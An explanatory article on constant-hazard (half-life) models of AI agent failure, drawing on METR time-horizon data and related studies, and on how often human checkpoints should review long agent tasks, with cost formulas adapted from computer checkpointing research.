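# Constant-hazard models of AI agent failure and the value of human checkpoints during long tasks

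## Task length, failure rates and what a checkpoint is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, choosing each step itself and using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Longer tasks give it more chances to go wrong. A constant-hazard model describes this risk with a single number, the chance per hour of work that the agent makes an error that ruins the result. This chance stays the same throughout the task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed such a model for AI agents in 2025. If the model is right, an agent's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and checkpoints could prevent much of this decline. A checkpoint is a planned stop at which a person finds the agent's errors and returns the work to a sound state.

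"An hour of work" needs a definition before any of this means much, because agents and people work at very different speeds.

### Measuring a task by human time

The usual measure of task length comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. The paper measures a task's length by its human time, T, which is how long a skilled person takes to do it. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies to run on a graphics processor, with the goal of making it thirty times as fast, takes eight hours.

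For most tasks, METR gets these times by paying people to do the work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one very slow person does not dominate the result.

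Human time is an odd measure of difficulty. In episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers takes about as long as solving a simple differential equation for people who can do both, although far fewer people can solve the equation. David Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, replied that the aim was to factor out expertise and approximate something like the number of actions a task requires. That makes human time a reasonable scale for counting an agent's chances to fail, but it still depends heavily on which people METR times. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the programmers who maintained it. METR's "two-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer two hours.

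METR also runs each agent on the tasks, at present six times per task, and records which attempts succeed. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of human time. It can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (T/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. That crossing point is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve crosses 80%; in March 2025 it was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a curve of that shape and a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, and would succeed on about 86% of two-hour tasks.

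A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and an agent may reliably complete some tasks of that length while reliably failing others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve is also poorly known at high success rates. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, almost none of them faulty. This makes it harder to judge how far an agent can go before it needs checking, since people relying on its work will often want much better than even odds.

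A time horizon is closer to the amount of human labour that an agent can replace half the time, not the length of time it can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one might finish in an afternoon a job that takes a person 16 hours. METR's suite also had no tasks in which a person and an agent go back and forth, according to the same METR note. Its horizons therefore describe agents working without checkpoints, and evidence on what a checkpoint adds must come from elsewhere.

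### Where time horizons stand

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year, according to METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The longest horizon for a public model is 27 hours, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

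The rate of growth is better established than the 27 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's method treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same held for the newest figure, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

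Such errors are most likely on long tasks, because timing people on them is slow and expensive. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others (METR, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates. Horizons are also hard to estimate when a strong agent passes nearly everything in an older suite, because there are few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which in March had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

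Human time may be an uneven scale for task difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but the straight line was close to right elsewhere. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in human time. A failure rate "per hour of human time" is uneven in the same way.

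These figures come mainly from software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. For tasks that require using a computer by sight, METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. Ordinary office work may be harder for agents too. Faisal reports an estimate by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, based on data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own use of AI. Naam estimated that, at an 80% success rate, horizons on real work were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. This is one person's calculation, reported at second hand, so the size of the gap deserves little trust. Its direction is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' data, in which agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length. Spacing checkpoints directly from METR's chart would therefore probably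 let an agent run too long.

### Failures, checkpoints and resets

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its billing system to a new database, a job that would take a person 16 hours. At the point a person would reach after five hours, the agent reads a column of prices as dollars when the figures are in cents. Nothing crashes, and the agent builds the invoices, the tax calculation and the monthly reports using the misread prices. The finished system charges customers a hundred times too much.

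That is a fatal error, one that will make the task fail unless somebody intervenes. It is also silent, because it goes unnoticed until someone checks. A typing mistake that the agent spots and repairs a minute later is neither fatal nor silent. The distinction matters because agents recover from some of their mistakes, and Kwa and colleagues name a greater ability to adapt to mistakes as one of the main reasons horizons have grown.

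The hazard, λ, is the chance that the agent makes a fatal error in the next small stretch of the task, given that it has made none so far, expressed per hour of human time. The survival curve, S(t), gives the probability that it has made no fatal error by point t. Imagine a hundred copies of the agent starting the billing job. If 20 of them make a fatal error in the first two hours, the survival curve stands at 80% at hour two. If 8 of the remaining 80 do so in the next two hours, it stands at 72% at hour four. The hazard averaged about 11% per hour over the first stretch and about 5% over the second, since it counts only the copies that were still sound when the stretch began. In symbols,

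$$\lambda(t) = -\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)}$$

so the hazard is the rate at which the survival curve falls, as a proportion of its current height. The numbers here are invented, and the hazard in them falls. In Ord's model it would stay the same from the first hour to the last.

Researchers can't observe this curve directly in METR's data, which record whether an attempt succeeded but not when it went wrong. They can plot the success rate on tasks of different lengths, and they often treat that as a survival curve too. This assumes that the first two hours of a 16-hour job are about as risky as a separate two-hour task. Those hours may be riskier if the job starts with design decisions that everything later depends on, or less risky if it starts with routine setup.

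The company can add a reviewer who checks the work after every two hours' worth of progress. The amount of task between two checkpoints is the review interval, τ, which here is two hours, so the reviewer has seven checkpoints before the final delivery. The reviewer can find the pricing error from hour five at the hour-six checkpoint, but may miss it. The probability that the reviewer notices an error that is present is the catch rate, q. The company can also gate the agent, which means the agent cannot go past hour six until the reviewer approves. Without gating, the agent may keep building while the reviewer is still reading.

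If the reviewer catches the error, the work is reset to its last verified state, in this case the version approved at hour four. The company loses two hours of progress. If nobody had looked until the end, everything built on the wrong prices since hour five would have been suspect.

After a reset, the agent can continue through a retry or a correction. In a retry, it attempts the same stretch again with no new information and may misread the column again. In a correction, the reviewer tells it what went wrong, in this case that the prices are in cents. A correction takes more effort from the reviewer, who must understand the error as well as notice that something is wrong.

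A 16-hour job with a checkpoint every two hours is still one job, not eight separate two-hour jobs. METR deliberately chooses tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, and counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that can be understood only by knowing what the agent has already tried. A reviewer at hour six therefore has to judge work that depends on the first five hours, and the agent's next two hours depend on whatever the reviewer accepts.

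### Autonomy on long tasks

Reviewing takes time. The alternative is autonomy, where a person gives the agent the job and looks only at the finished result. The case for autonomy seems strongest for long jobs, partly because they are worth more. Kwa and colleagues describe one-minute tasks as components of useful work, say the shortest projects with economic value of their own take around an hour, and call eight-hour tasks meaningfully valuable software projects. Delegating a long job also saves more time. If briefing an agent and checking its result take 20 minutes, delegating a half-hour task saves a person 10 minutes, while delegating the billing job saves more than 15 hours.

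Interruptions also take more time as a job grows, so avoiding one saves more. A reviewer at hour 14 has far more to read than one at hour two, and an agent that works several times faster than a person sits idle while it waits for approval. According to METR, a more capable agent that needed half as many human interventions would probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention would take more labour. That would increase both the labour saved when an intervention proves unnecessary and the labour required when one is needed. METR does not recommend handing over every task within an agent's horizon, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

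But if errors accumulate as a task goes on, a 16-hour job is more likely than a two-hour job to go wrong somewhere, and more finished work could be lost when it does. Human review may therefore save the most work on the same tasks where a company gains most by leaving the agent alone.

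## The constant-hazard model and the evidence for it

Suppose the agent on the 16-hour billing job has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. METR's logistic curve gives its chance of success on jobs of other lengths, but the form of the curve is borrowed from psychological testing and doesn't explain why agents fail more on longer tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that they fail more because a long task is a series of smaller ones, and the agent has to complete all of them.

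### From subtasks to a half-life

Divide a task into N subtasks that each take a person the same time, Δ. Suppose the agent completes each one with probability p, however many it has already completed, and that a single failure ruins the whole task. To succeed, the agent needs N successes in a row. Since N is the task's human time T divided by Δ,

$$S(T) = p^{N} = p^{T/\Delta} = e^{-\lambda T}, \qquad \text{where } \lambda = -\frac{\ln p}{\Delta}$$

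The success rate falls exponentially with human time, and the hazard λ is the same at every point in the task. The half-life H is the length at which success is 50%, so H equals ln 2 divided by λ, and the same curve becomes

$$S(T) = 2^{-T/H}$$

Each additional half-life of work halves the chance of success. The billing agent has a half-life of 16 hours, so λ is about 0.043 per hour, which means a 4.2% chance of a fatal error in any given hour.

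Ord assumes that the subtasks are independent, but the formula only requires that the chance of completing the next subtask, given that all the earlier ones succeeded, stays at p. What happens after a fatal error doesn't affect the survival curve, because the task has already failed. If one agent's first error sets off ten more and another's stays isolated, the two could still have identical survival curves, although a reviewer would have much more to clean up after the first agent.

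The length of a subtask, Δ, has disappeared from the final formula. This is convenient, since any list of the "subtasks" in a billing system would be arbitrary. Ord's example is an hour of work, which could be one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute ones. The chance of success is the same in each case. The billing agent gets through an hour with probability 95.8% and through a minute with probability 99.93%, and sixty of those minutes multiply to 95.8% again. In general,

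$$S(a+b) = S(a)\,S(b)$$

for any two stretches of work a and b, and exponential curves are the only declining curves for which this holds.

The same equation makes the model memoryless. Dividing both sides by S(a) gives S(b) as the chance of getting through b more hours after surviving the first a. An agent that has worked for ten hours without a fatal error is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in its first, and its median remaining run is still 16 hours. Radioactive atoms behave this way, but Ord calls it a surprising property for something that reasons. After ten hours, a person might know the old database well and make fewer mistakes, or be tired and make more.

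Ord asks why an agent with an eight-hour time horizon can't do a 16-hour task by doing eight hours of work twice. Under the constant-hazard model, an agent with a 50% chance of getting each eight-hour half right has only a 25% chance of getting both right.

### Rules of thumb

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks should succeed on 81% of two-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. Halving the length takes the square root of the success rate, so repeated halving raises a 50% success rate to 71%, then 84%, then 92%.

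The horizon for any required success rate p follows from the half-life:

$$T_p = H \cdot \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

For a 99.9% success rate, ln 0.999 / ln 0.5 is about 0.00144, so the time horizon is roughly one seven-hundredth of the half-life. The table applies the formula to the billing agent. Its last column shows a METR-style logistic curve with the same 50% horizon and an 80% horizon one fifth as long.

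| Required success rate | Fraction of half-life | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, METR-style curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 32 hours | 57 hours |
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 83 seconds | 19 seconds |

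A constant hazard predicts higher success rates than the METR-style curve for tasks shorter than the half-life and lower rates for longer tasks. At 99% reliability, it allows tasks about three times as long. On either curve, high reliability requires tasks much shorter than the half-life. Under a constant hazard, each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, reduces the allowable task length by a factor of about ten.

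If horizons double every seven months, as they did when Ord wrote, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about a year after the 50% horizon. He puts the lag at about two years for 90%, four for 99% and six for 99.9%. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the four lags shrink to about six months, ten months, 22 months and just under three years.

Ord also pointed out that the model can explain why the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same pace, since halving the hazard doubles every horizon. This is weak support for a constant hazard. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), a version of his essay on the website of the research organisation Forethought, explains that cutting the hazard by the same factor at every point stretches the whole survival curve sideways, whatever its shape. An agent whose hazard falls or rises during a task could therefore show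 the same pattern. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, which suggests that developers have been reducing the hazard evenly along the curve.

### The fit to METR's tasks

Ord's evidence comes from METR's original suite of 170 tasks. METR ran each agent about eight times on each task. Its chart for six agents showed the success rate in each band of task length, with a logistic curve for each agent, and Ord added an exponential curve for each. Judged by eye, the exponential fitted about as well as the logistic overall, better for some agents and worse for others. Since the fits were similar, Ord thought the exponential more likely to be right because it is simpler, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two.

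That is a reasonable argument if the fits are similar, but a chart like this is weak evidence that they are. For tasks shorter than the 50% horizon, a logistic curve whose 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon stays within five percentage points of an exponential with the same 50% horizon. At four times the 50% horizon, the logistic gives a 20% success rate and the exponential gives 6%. Distinguishing the two requires many tasks well beyond what the agent can usually do, but METR has the fewest tasks and the least certain human times among long tasks.

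The ratio of the two horizons is easier to check. Under a constant hazard, every agent's 80% horizon should be 0.322 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

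He was probably right about that one agent, but it was one of the more favourable cases. Kwa and colleagues reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the ratios of the two ranged from about 0.17 to 0.25, all below the constant-hazard prediction. Because every agent attempted the same tasks, a quirk of the task suite could have shifted all the ratios in the same direction.

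The fitting method also affected the ratio. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a mistake, corrected in March 2026, that penalised steep curves. This made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, reports METR's figures from that month for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes for the 50% horizon and 20 minutes for the 80% horizon. The ratio is now 0.36, which is slightly above the constant-hazard prediction; before the correction it was below.

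A stronger agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had a very different ratio of roughly a tenth, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. But when METR counted every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon dropped to nine hours and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A few failures on easy tasks can change the fitted curve that much, so the ratio is poor evidence about how the hazard behaves several hours into a task.

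Ord called his results merely suggestive and asked for a formal comparison between the exponential curve and METR's. In its note, METR came close to this by testing a range of curves, hiding one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results for that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent predicted best. The Weibull curve, which includes the exponential as the special case k = 1, did about as well as METR's usual curve, but METR did not test the plain exponential. By February 2026, Ord had concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably falls during a task.

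Ord had also noticed from the start that people don't follow the exponential. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to 25% at three hours and about 0.4% at twelve, but it was still above 20% at twelve. Perhaps people are better than AI at repairing a subtask that went wrong. If so, Ord argued, AI's weakness at this would be an important inefficiency in current systems.

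But a mixture of people with different abilities would produce a similar curve. Suppose half the testers had a half-life of 27 minutes and the other half 10 hours. The group would succeed 50% of the time at 1.5 hours and 22% at 12 hours, even though each person had a constant hazard. The human data are also compromised because METR paid its testers in a way that rewarded quick guesses and giving up early. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour human horizon artificially low for that reason. I would not rely on this comparison in either direction.

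### A test on Project Euler problems

The evidence so far comes from one suite of mostly software tasks, and Ord left open whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the same exponential form on mathematics. Project Euler is a website that publishes problems needing both mathematical insight and programming, each with a single numerical answer. It records how long after publication each registered user first submits the correct answer. Holmes and Schmitt used the geometric mean of the five fastest times as a problem's human time, because slower solvers may have started late.

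Their data cover 3,840 attempts at 50 problems by 26 model configurations. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, sometimes inside a larger problem-solving program. For each of the 22 configurations with enough data, they sorted the problems by human time, split them into six equal groups and calculated the success rate in each. If the hazard is constant, the logarithm of the success rate falls linearly with human time. They fitted such a line for each configuration, forcing it to start at 100% success at zero human time.

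The lines fitted fairly well. The median R², which is 1 when every point lies on the line, was 0.92, and 13 of the 22 configurations were above 0.90. Half-lives ranged from 0.12 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4.07 hours for GPT-5.4, which had an R² of 0.994. When Holmes and Schmitt let the lines start anywhere, 18 of the 22 started between 85% and 115%, so forcing them through 100% had not distorted the fits much. The lines fitted some configurations badly, including GPT-5.1, with an R² of 0.47, and GPT-5, with 0.65. Holmes and Schmitt had no clear explanation for this.

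Six points per line is very few, and the estimates change with the number of groups. GPT-5.4's half-life was 3.76 hours with five groups and 5.01 hours with eight. Groups in which a model solved nothing were excluded because zero has no logarithm. This removes the hardest problems, where an exponential differs most from alternative models, and probably lengthens the half-lives of weaker models.

Holmes and Schmitt also fitted METR-style curves to the same attempts. In 18 of the 19 configurations for which they list both horizons, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is larger than the 0.322 that a constant hazard predicts, and it is typically about half. The individual estimates have wide margins, but the direction is consistent, with success staying high for longer and then dropping faster than an exponential would. METR's original ratios were smaller than predicted, so the exponential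 may be a decent compromise between kinds of task without being quite right for either.

The results also depend on whose solving times are used to measure task length. GPT-5.4 has a 50% horizon of 2.7 hours using only the fastest solver for each problem, and 107 hours using the fastest fifty. The switch also changes the shape of the success curve, which would not happen if it stretched all human times equally. GPT-5.4's ratio of 80% to 50% horizon falls from 0.31 to 0.16, while Claude Opus 4.6's rises from 0.31 to 0.39. A hazard that is constant per hour of one group's time can therefore rise or fall per hour of another's.

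Holmes and Schmitt regard their result as encouraging but not decisive, partly because Project Euler problems often depend on finding one mathematical shortcut, after which there is little work left to get wrong. This makes them an unusual test for a model of long chains of steps. Experiments built around long runs have had mixed results so far. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that a constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, while *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that success fell faster than a constant rate would predict.

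### Whether agents recover from mistakes

Ord argued that an exponential decline in success is indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that it suggests AI agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. An agent that could repair a failed subtask would not have to fail the whole task.

The trouble is that the hazard counts only the mistakes an agent fails to repair. Suppose an agent makes e mistakes per hour and repairs a fraction r of them. Then

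$$\lambda = e\,(1-r)$$

and the survival curve reveals only the product. The billing agent's hazard of 0.043 per hour could come from one mistake every 23 hours, none of them ever repaired. It could equally come from one mistake every hour, with about 96% repaired. The first agent is careful and helpless, the second sloppy and resilient, and both have a half-life of 16 hours.

More direct evidence requires watching agents work. When Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs, they attributed 12 of 31 failures by GPT-4 to repeating an action that had already failed, but only 2 of 32 by the later model o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. The samples are small, and o1 was failing on harder tasks, but the counts suggest that agents had become much better at one kind of recovery, trying something else after an action fails, before Ord wrote. A single mistake also rarely causes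 failure on METR's tasks, so a chain of steps in which any mistake ends the run can't describe them literally.

An exponential curve could arise even without random slips. Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, treats each task as a draw of subtasks from a large pool, some of which the agent can't do. If it can do 98% of the pool, a task with 50 subtasks has a 36% chance of containing only subtasks the agent can do. Longer tasks contain more subtasks, so the success rate falls exponentially with length, as in Ord's model, but the outcome of any particular task may be settled before the agent begins.

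Repeated runs can help tell these accounts apart. If random slips caused every failure and all tasks of a given length were equally risky, six runs of a task as long as the agent's half-life would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated runs were unanimous. METR's curve predicts about 60% if runs are independent, a figure well above 3% because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given agent. Failures therefore cluster on particular tasks much more than they would by chance.

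A better-fitting success curve would not show whether an agent's hazard is constant within a task. METR observes each task at only one length, so its data mix changes in risk within a task with differences between tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the same METR-style curve can come from agents whose hazard falls, stays constant or rises within each task, given suitable differences in difficulty between tasks. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these three cases, because they produce the same success rate at every task length.

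The cause of failure matters more than the shape of the curve to someone deciding whether to add checkpoints. A retry will probably succeed if the billing agent misread the price column by chance, but only a correction will help if the agent has no way of knowing the right unit.

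## What a perfect checkpoint is worth under a constant hazard

Suppose the company gives its 16-hour billing job to a weaker agent with a half-life of four hours. The job lasts four half-lives, so the agent has a 1/16 chance, or 6.25%, of getting it right. Its hazard λ is about 0.173 per hour, which means a 16% chance of a fatal error in any given hour.

We assume a perfect reviewer to find the most that checkpoints could do for this agent. Fatal errors go unnoticed until the next review, which always catches them, and the reviewer never rejects sound work. When a review finds an error, the agent is reset to the previous checkpoint and redoes the work since then with the same chance of success as before. The company continues until the whole job is right.

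### The cost of finishing the job

The agent completes a stretch of length τ without a fatal error with probability $e^{-\lambda\tau}$. Something that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so a stretch takes $e^{\lambda\tau}$ attempts. A failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, because the agent works on to the end of the stretch before anyone notices the error. The job has T/τ stretches, and each attempt takes τ hours of work and one review. The expected totals are therefore

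$$\text{agent work} = T\,e^{\lambda\tau}, \qquad \text{reviews} = \frac{T}{\tau}\,e^{\lambda\tau}$$

The work is in hours of human time, and the reviews include the final one at delivery.

If the reviewer looks only at the finished job, τ equals T, and the agent needs an average of 16 attempts, or 256 hours of work. With a check every two hours, the agent completes each stretch 71% of the time, and the job takes an average of about 22.6 hours of work and 11.3 reviews. With a check every four hours, it completes each stretch half the time, and the job takes an average of 32 hours of work and eight reviews.

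For a fixed interval between checkpoints, the expected hours of work and number of reviews both grow in proportion to T. A 32-hour job with two-hour checks takes 45.3 hours of work and 22.6 reviews, twice as much of each as a 16-hour job. With only a final review, it takes 256 attempts and 8,192 hours. With checkpoints, the exponent in the formula depends on the time between checkpoints, which the company can choose, rather than on the length of the job.

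Checkpoints also make the agent's working time more predictable. With only a final review, the standard deviation is about 248 hours, nearly as large as the average, and the agent has roughly a one-in-seven chance of needing more than 500 hours. With a check every two hours, the standard deviation is about four hours.

Equal stretches between checkpoints are best when the hazard is constant. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues proved this for long computer calculations in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), and the same reasoning applies to agents. Lengthening one stretch adds more expected work than shortening another by the same amount saves. Two eight-hour stretches take the weaker agent 64 hours of work, whereas a four-hour stretch and a 12-hour stretch take 104. Unequal spacing can be better when the hazard changes during the task.

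### How often to check

Frequent checks save agent work but usually require more reviews. Let a be the cost of one hour's worth of agent work, and r the cost of a review. The expected cost of each hour's progress on the job is

$$\left(a + \frac{r}{\tau}\right)e^{\lambda\tau}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives $a\lambda\tau^2 + r\lambda\tau - r = 0$, and the positive solution is the best interval:

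$$\tau^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 + \frac{4r}{a\lambda}} - \frac{r}{a}\right)$$

When r is small, this is close to $\sqrt{r/(a\lambda)}$. Reviewing adds r/τ per hour of progress, which falls as the interval grows. Repeated work adds about aλτ, which rises with the interval because a longer stretch is more likely to fail and takes more work to repeat. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives the square root.

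When agent work is free, only the number of reviews matters, and the best interval between reviews is 1/λ, or 1.44 half-lives. For the weaker agent this is 5.8 hours. Each stretch then succeeds 37% of the time and takes 2.7 attempts on average. Waiting longer than 1/λ never helps, because failed stretches add more reviews than the longer interval removes.

The table shows the 16-hour job at invented prices. An hour's worth of agent work costs $5, and a review costs $5 for a quick look or $50 for half an hour of a professional's time.

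| Check every | Chance a stretch is sound | Agent work | Reviews | Total with $5 reviews | Total with $50 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 19.0 hours | 19.0 | $190 | $1,047 |
| 2 hours | 71% | 22.6 hours | 11.3 | $170 | $679 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 32 hours | 8 | $200 | $560 |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 40% | 40.3 hours | 7.6 | $239 | $580 |
| 8 hours | 25% | 64 hours | 8 | $360 | $720 |
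| 16 hours (final review only) | 6.25% | 256 hours | 16 | $1,360 | $2,080 |

By the formula, the best interval between checks is just under two hours if each review costs $5 and 4.1 hours if each costs $50. A professional paid $100 an hour would do the whole job for $1,600. With $50 reviews, using this agent costs more than $1,600 if the reviewer checks only at the end, but about a third of $1,600 if the reviewer checks every four hours.

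The company doesn't need to know the half-life precisely. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. If the company spaced its checkpoints using a half-life that was wrong by that much, it would overpay by about 7% with $5 reviews and around 20% with $50 reviews.

A much better agent may need no checkpoints during this job. With a half-life of 40 hours, ten times as long, the best interval between $50 reviews is about 19.5 hours. That is longer than the job, so a single review at the end is cheapest.

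At the other extreme, very unreliable agents need a checkpoint at nearly every step. In a simulation of multi-step image editing, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that this schedule was best once accuracy per step fell to 70% or less. *Cadence* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents that received periodic guidance. In runs that were in serious trouble, the agents resolved 24% of their problems when inspected every three steps and 14% when inspected every 15. In healthy runs, they resolved at least 88% at every interval tested.

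A fixed price per review is the least realistic part of this calculation, since eight hours of work take longer to read than two. Suppose a review has a fixed cost r₀, for the interruption and for remembering what the job is about, plus a cost r₁ for each hour of work under review. The cost per hour of progress becomes

$$\left(a + r_1 + \frac{r_0}{\tau}\right)e^{\lambda\tau}$$

This is the earlier formula with r₀ as the price of a review and a + r₁ as the price of agent work. Only the fixed cost favours long intervals, while the reading cost favours short ones because someone has to read each repeated stretch again. If a review takes ten minutes plus five minutes per hour of work, a four-hour stretch still costs $50 to review, but the best interval falls from 4.1 hours to 2.1. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the whole cost of a check is proportional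 to the amount of work, the best policy is to check after every step.

Their paper derives the same cost function, counted in steps instead of hours, and tests it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The task was a chain of 16 calculations, each of which multiplied the previous result by one number, added another and kept the last 16 digits. The model got a step wrong about 4.9% of the time. A program checked the work perfectly and sent the model back to the last verified result after an error. Zhao and colleagues counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls and predicted which of the intervals they tested would use the fewest calls in total. They correctly predicted 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively. When a check counted as one call, they predicted that checking every four steps would use the equivalent of 24.4 calls, and measured 24.2.

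The experiment is good evidence that the formula works when its conditions hold, but it was largely designed to meet those conditions. The checker could not miss an error, and nothing the model did was hard to undo. The chain was also only slightly longer than one half-life, about 14 steps, so the experiment did not test the long tasks on which checkpoints should save the most.

### Crashes and silent errors

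Computer scientists worked on a similar problem long before there were AI agents. A long calculation on an unreliable machine periodically saves its state, so that after a failure it can restart from the last saved copy. Engineers call the saved copy a checkpoint, though nobody inspects it. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses work. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, found that the best interval is about

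$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{\lambda}}$$

where r is the time it takes to save and λ is the failure rate. Young's example was an IBM computer that ran for 14.7 hours between failures on average and took 15 seconds to save. The best interval was 21 minutes.

If a is 1, so that all costs are in hours of machine time, the approximation for perfect reviews is $\sqrt{r/\lambda}$. Young's interval is longer by a factor of √2. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, explain the difference by when each kind of failure comes to light. Young assumed that operators notice a failure as soon as it happens. On average it happens halfway through an interval, so it destroys half an interval of work. A silent error comes to light only at the check at the end, so the whole interval is lost. The two costs per hour of progress are approximately

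$$\text{crashes: } \frac{r}{\tau} + \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}, \qquad \text{silent errors: } \frac{r}{\tau} + \lambda\tau$$

and minimising each gives the two formulas.

The silent-error version comes from research on supercomputers, where a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory without stopping the calculation. In *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2017) analysed a scheme in which the machine verifies its data immediately before each save. They derived a best interval between saves of $\sqrt{(V+C)/\lambda}$, where V is the time to verify and C is the time to save. This is the formula for perfect reviews, with V + C as the time a review takes.

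Real agents fail in both ways, since some of their errors stop the program from running. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal resilience patterns to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, combined the two in one formula, in which crashes count for half as much as silent errors:

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{V+C}{\lambda_{\text{silent}} + \lambda_{\text{crash}}/2}}$$

If half of the weaker agent's fatal errors were crashes, its best checkpoint interval under the formula would be about 15% longer than if all of them were silent.

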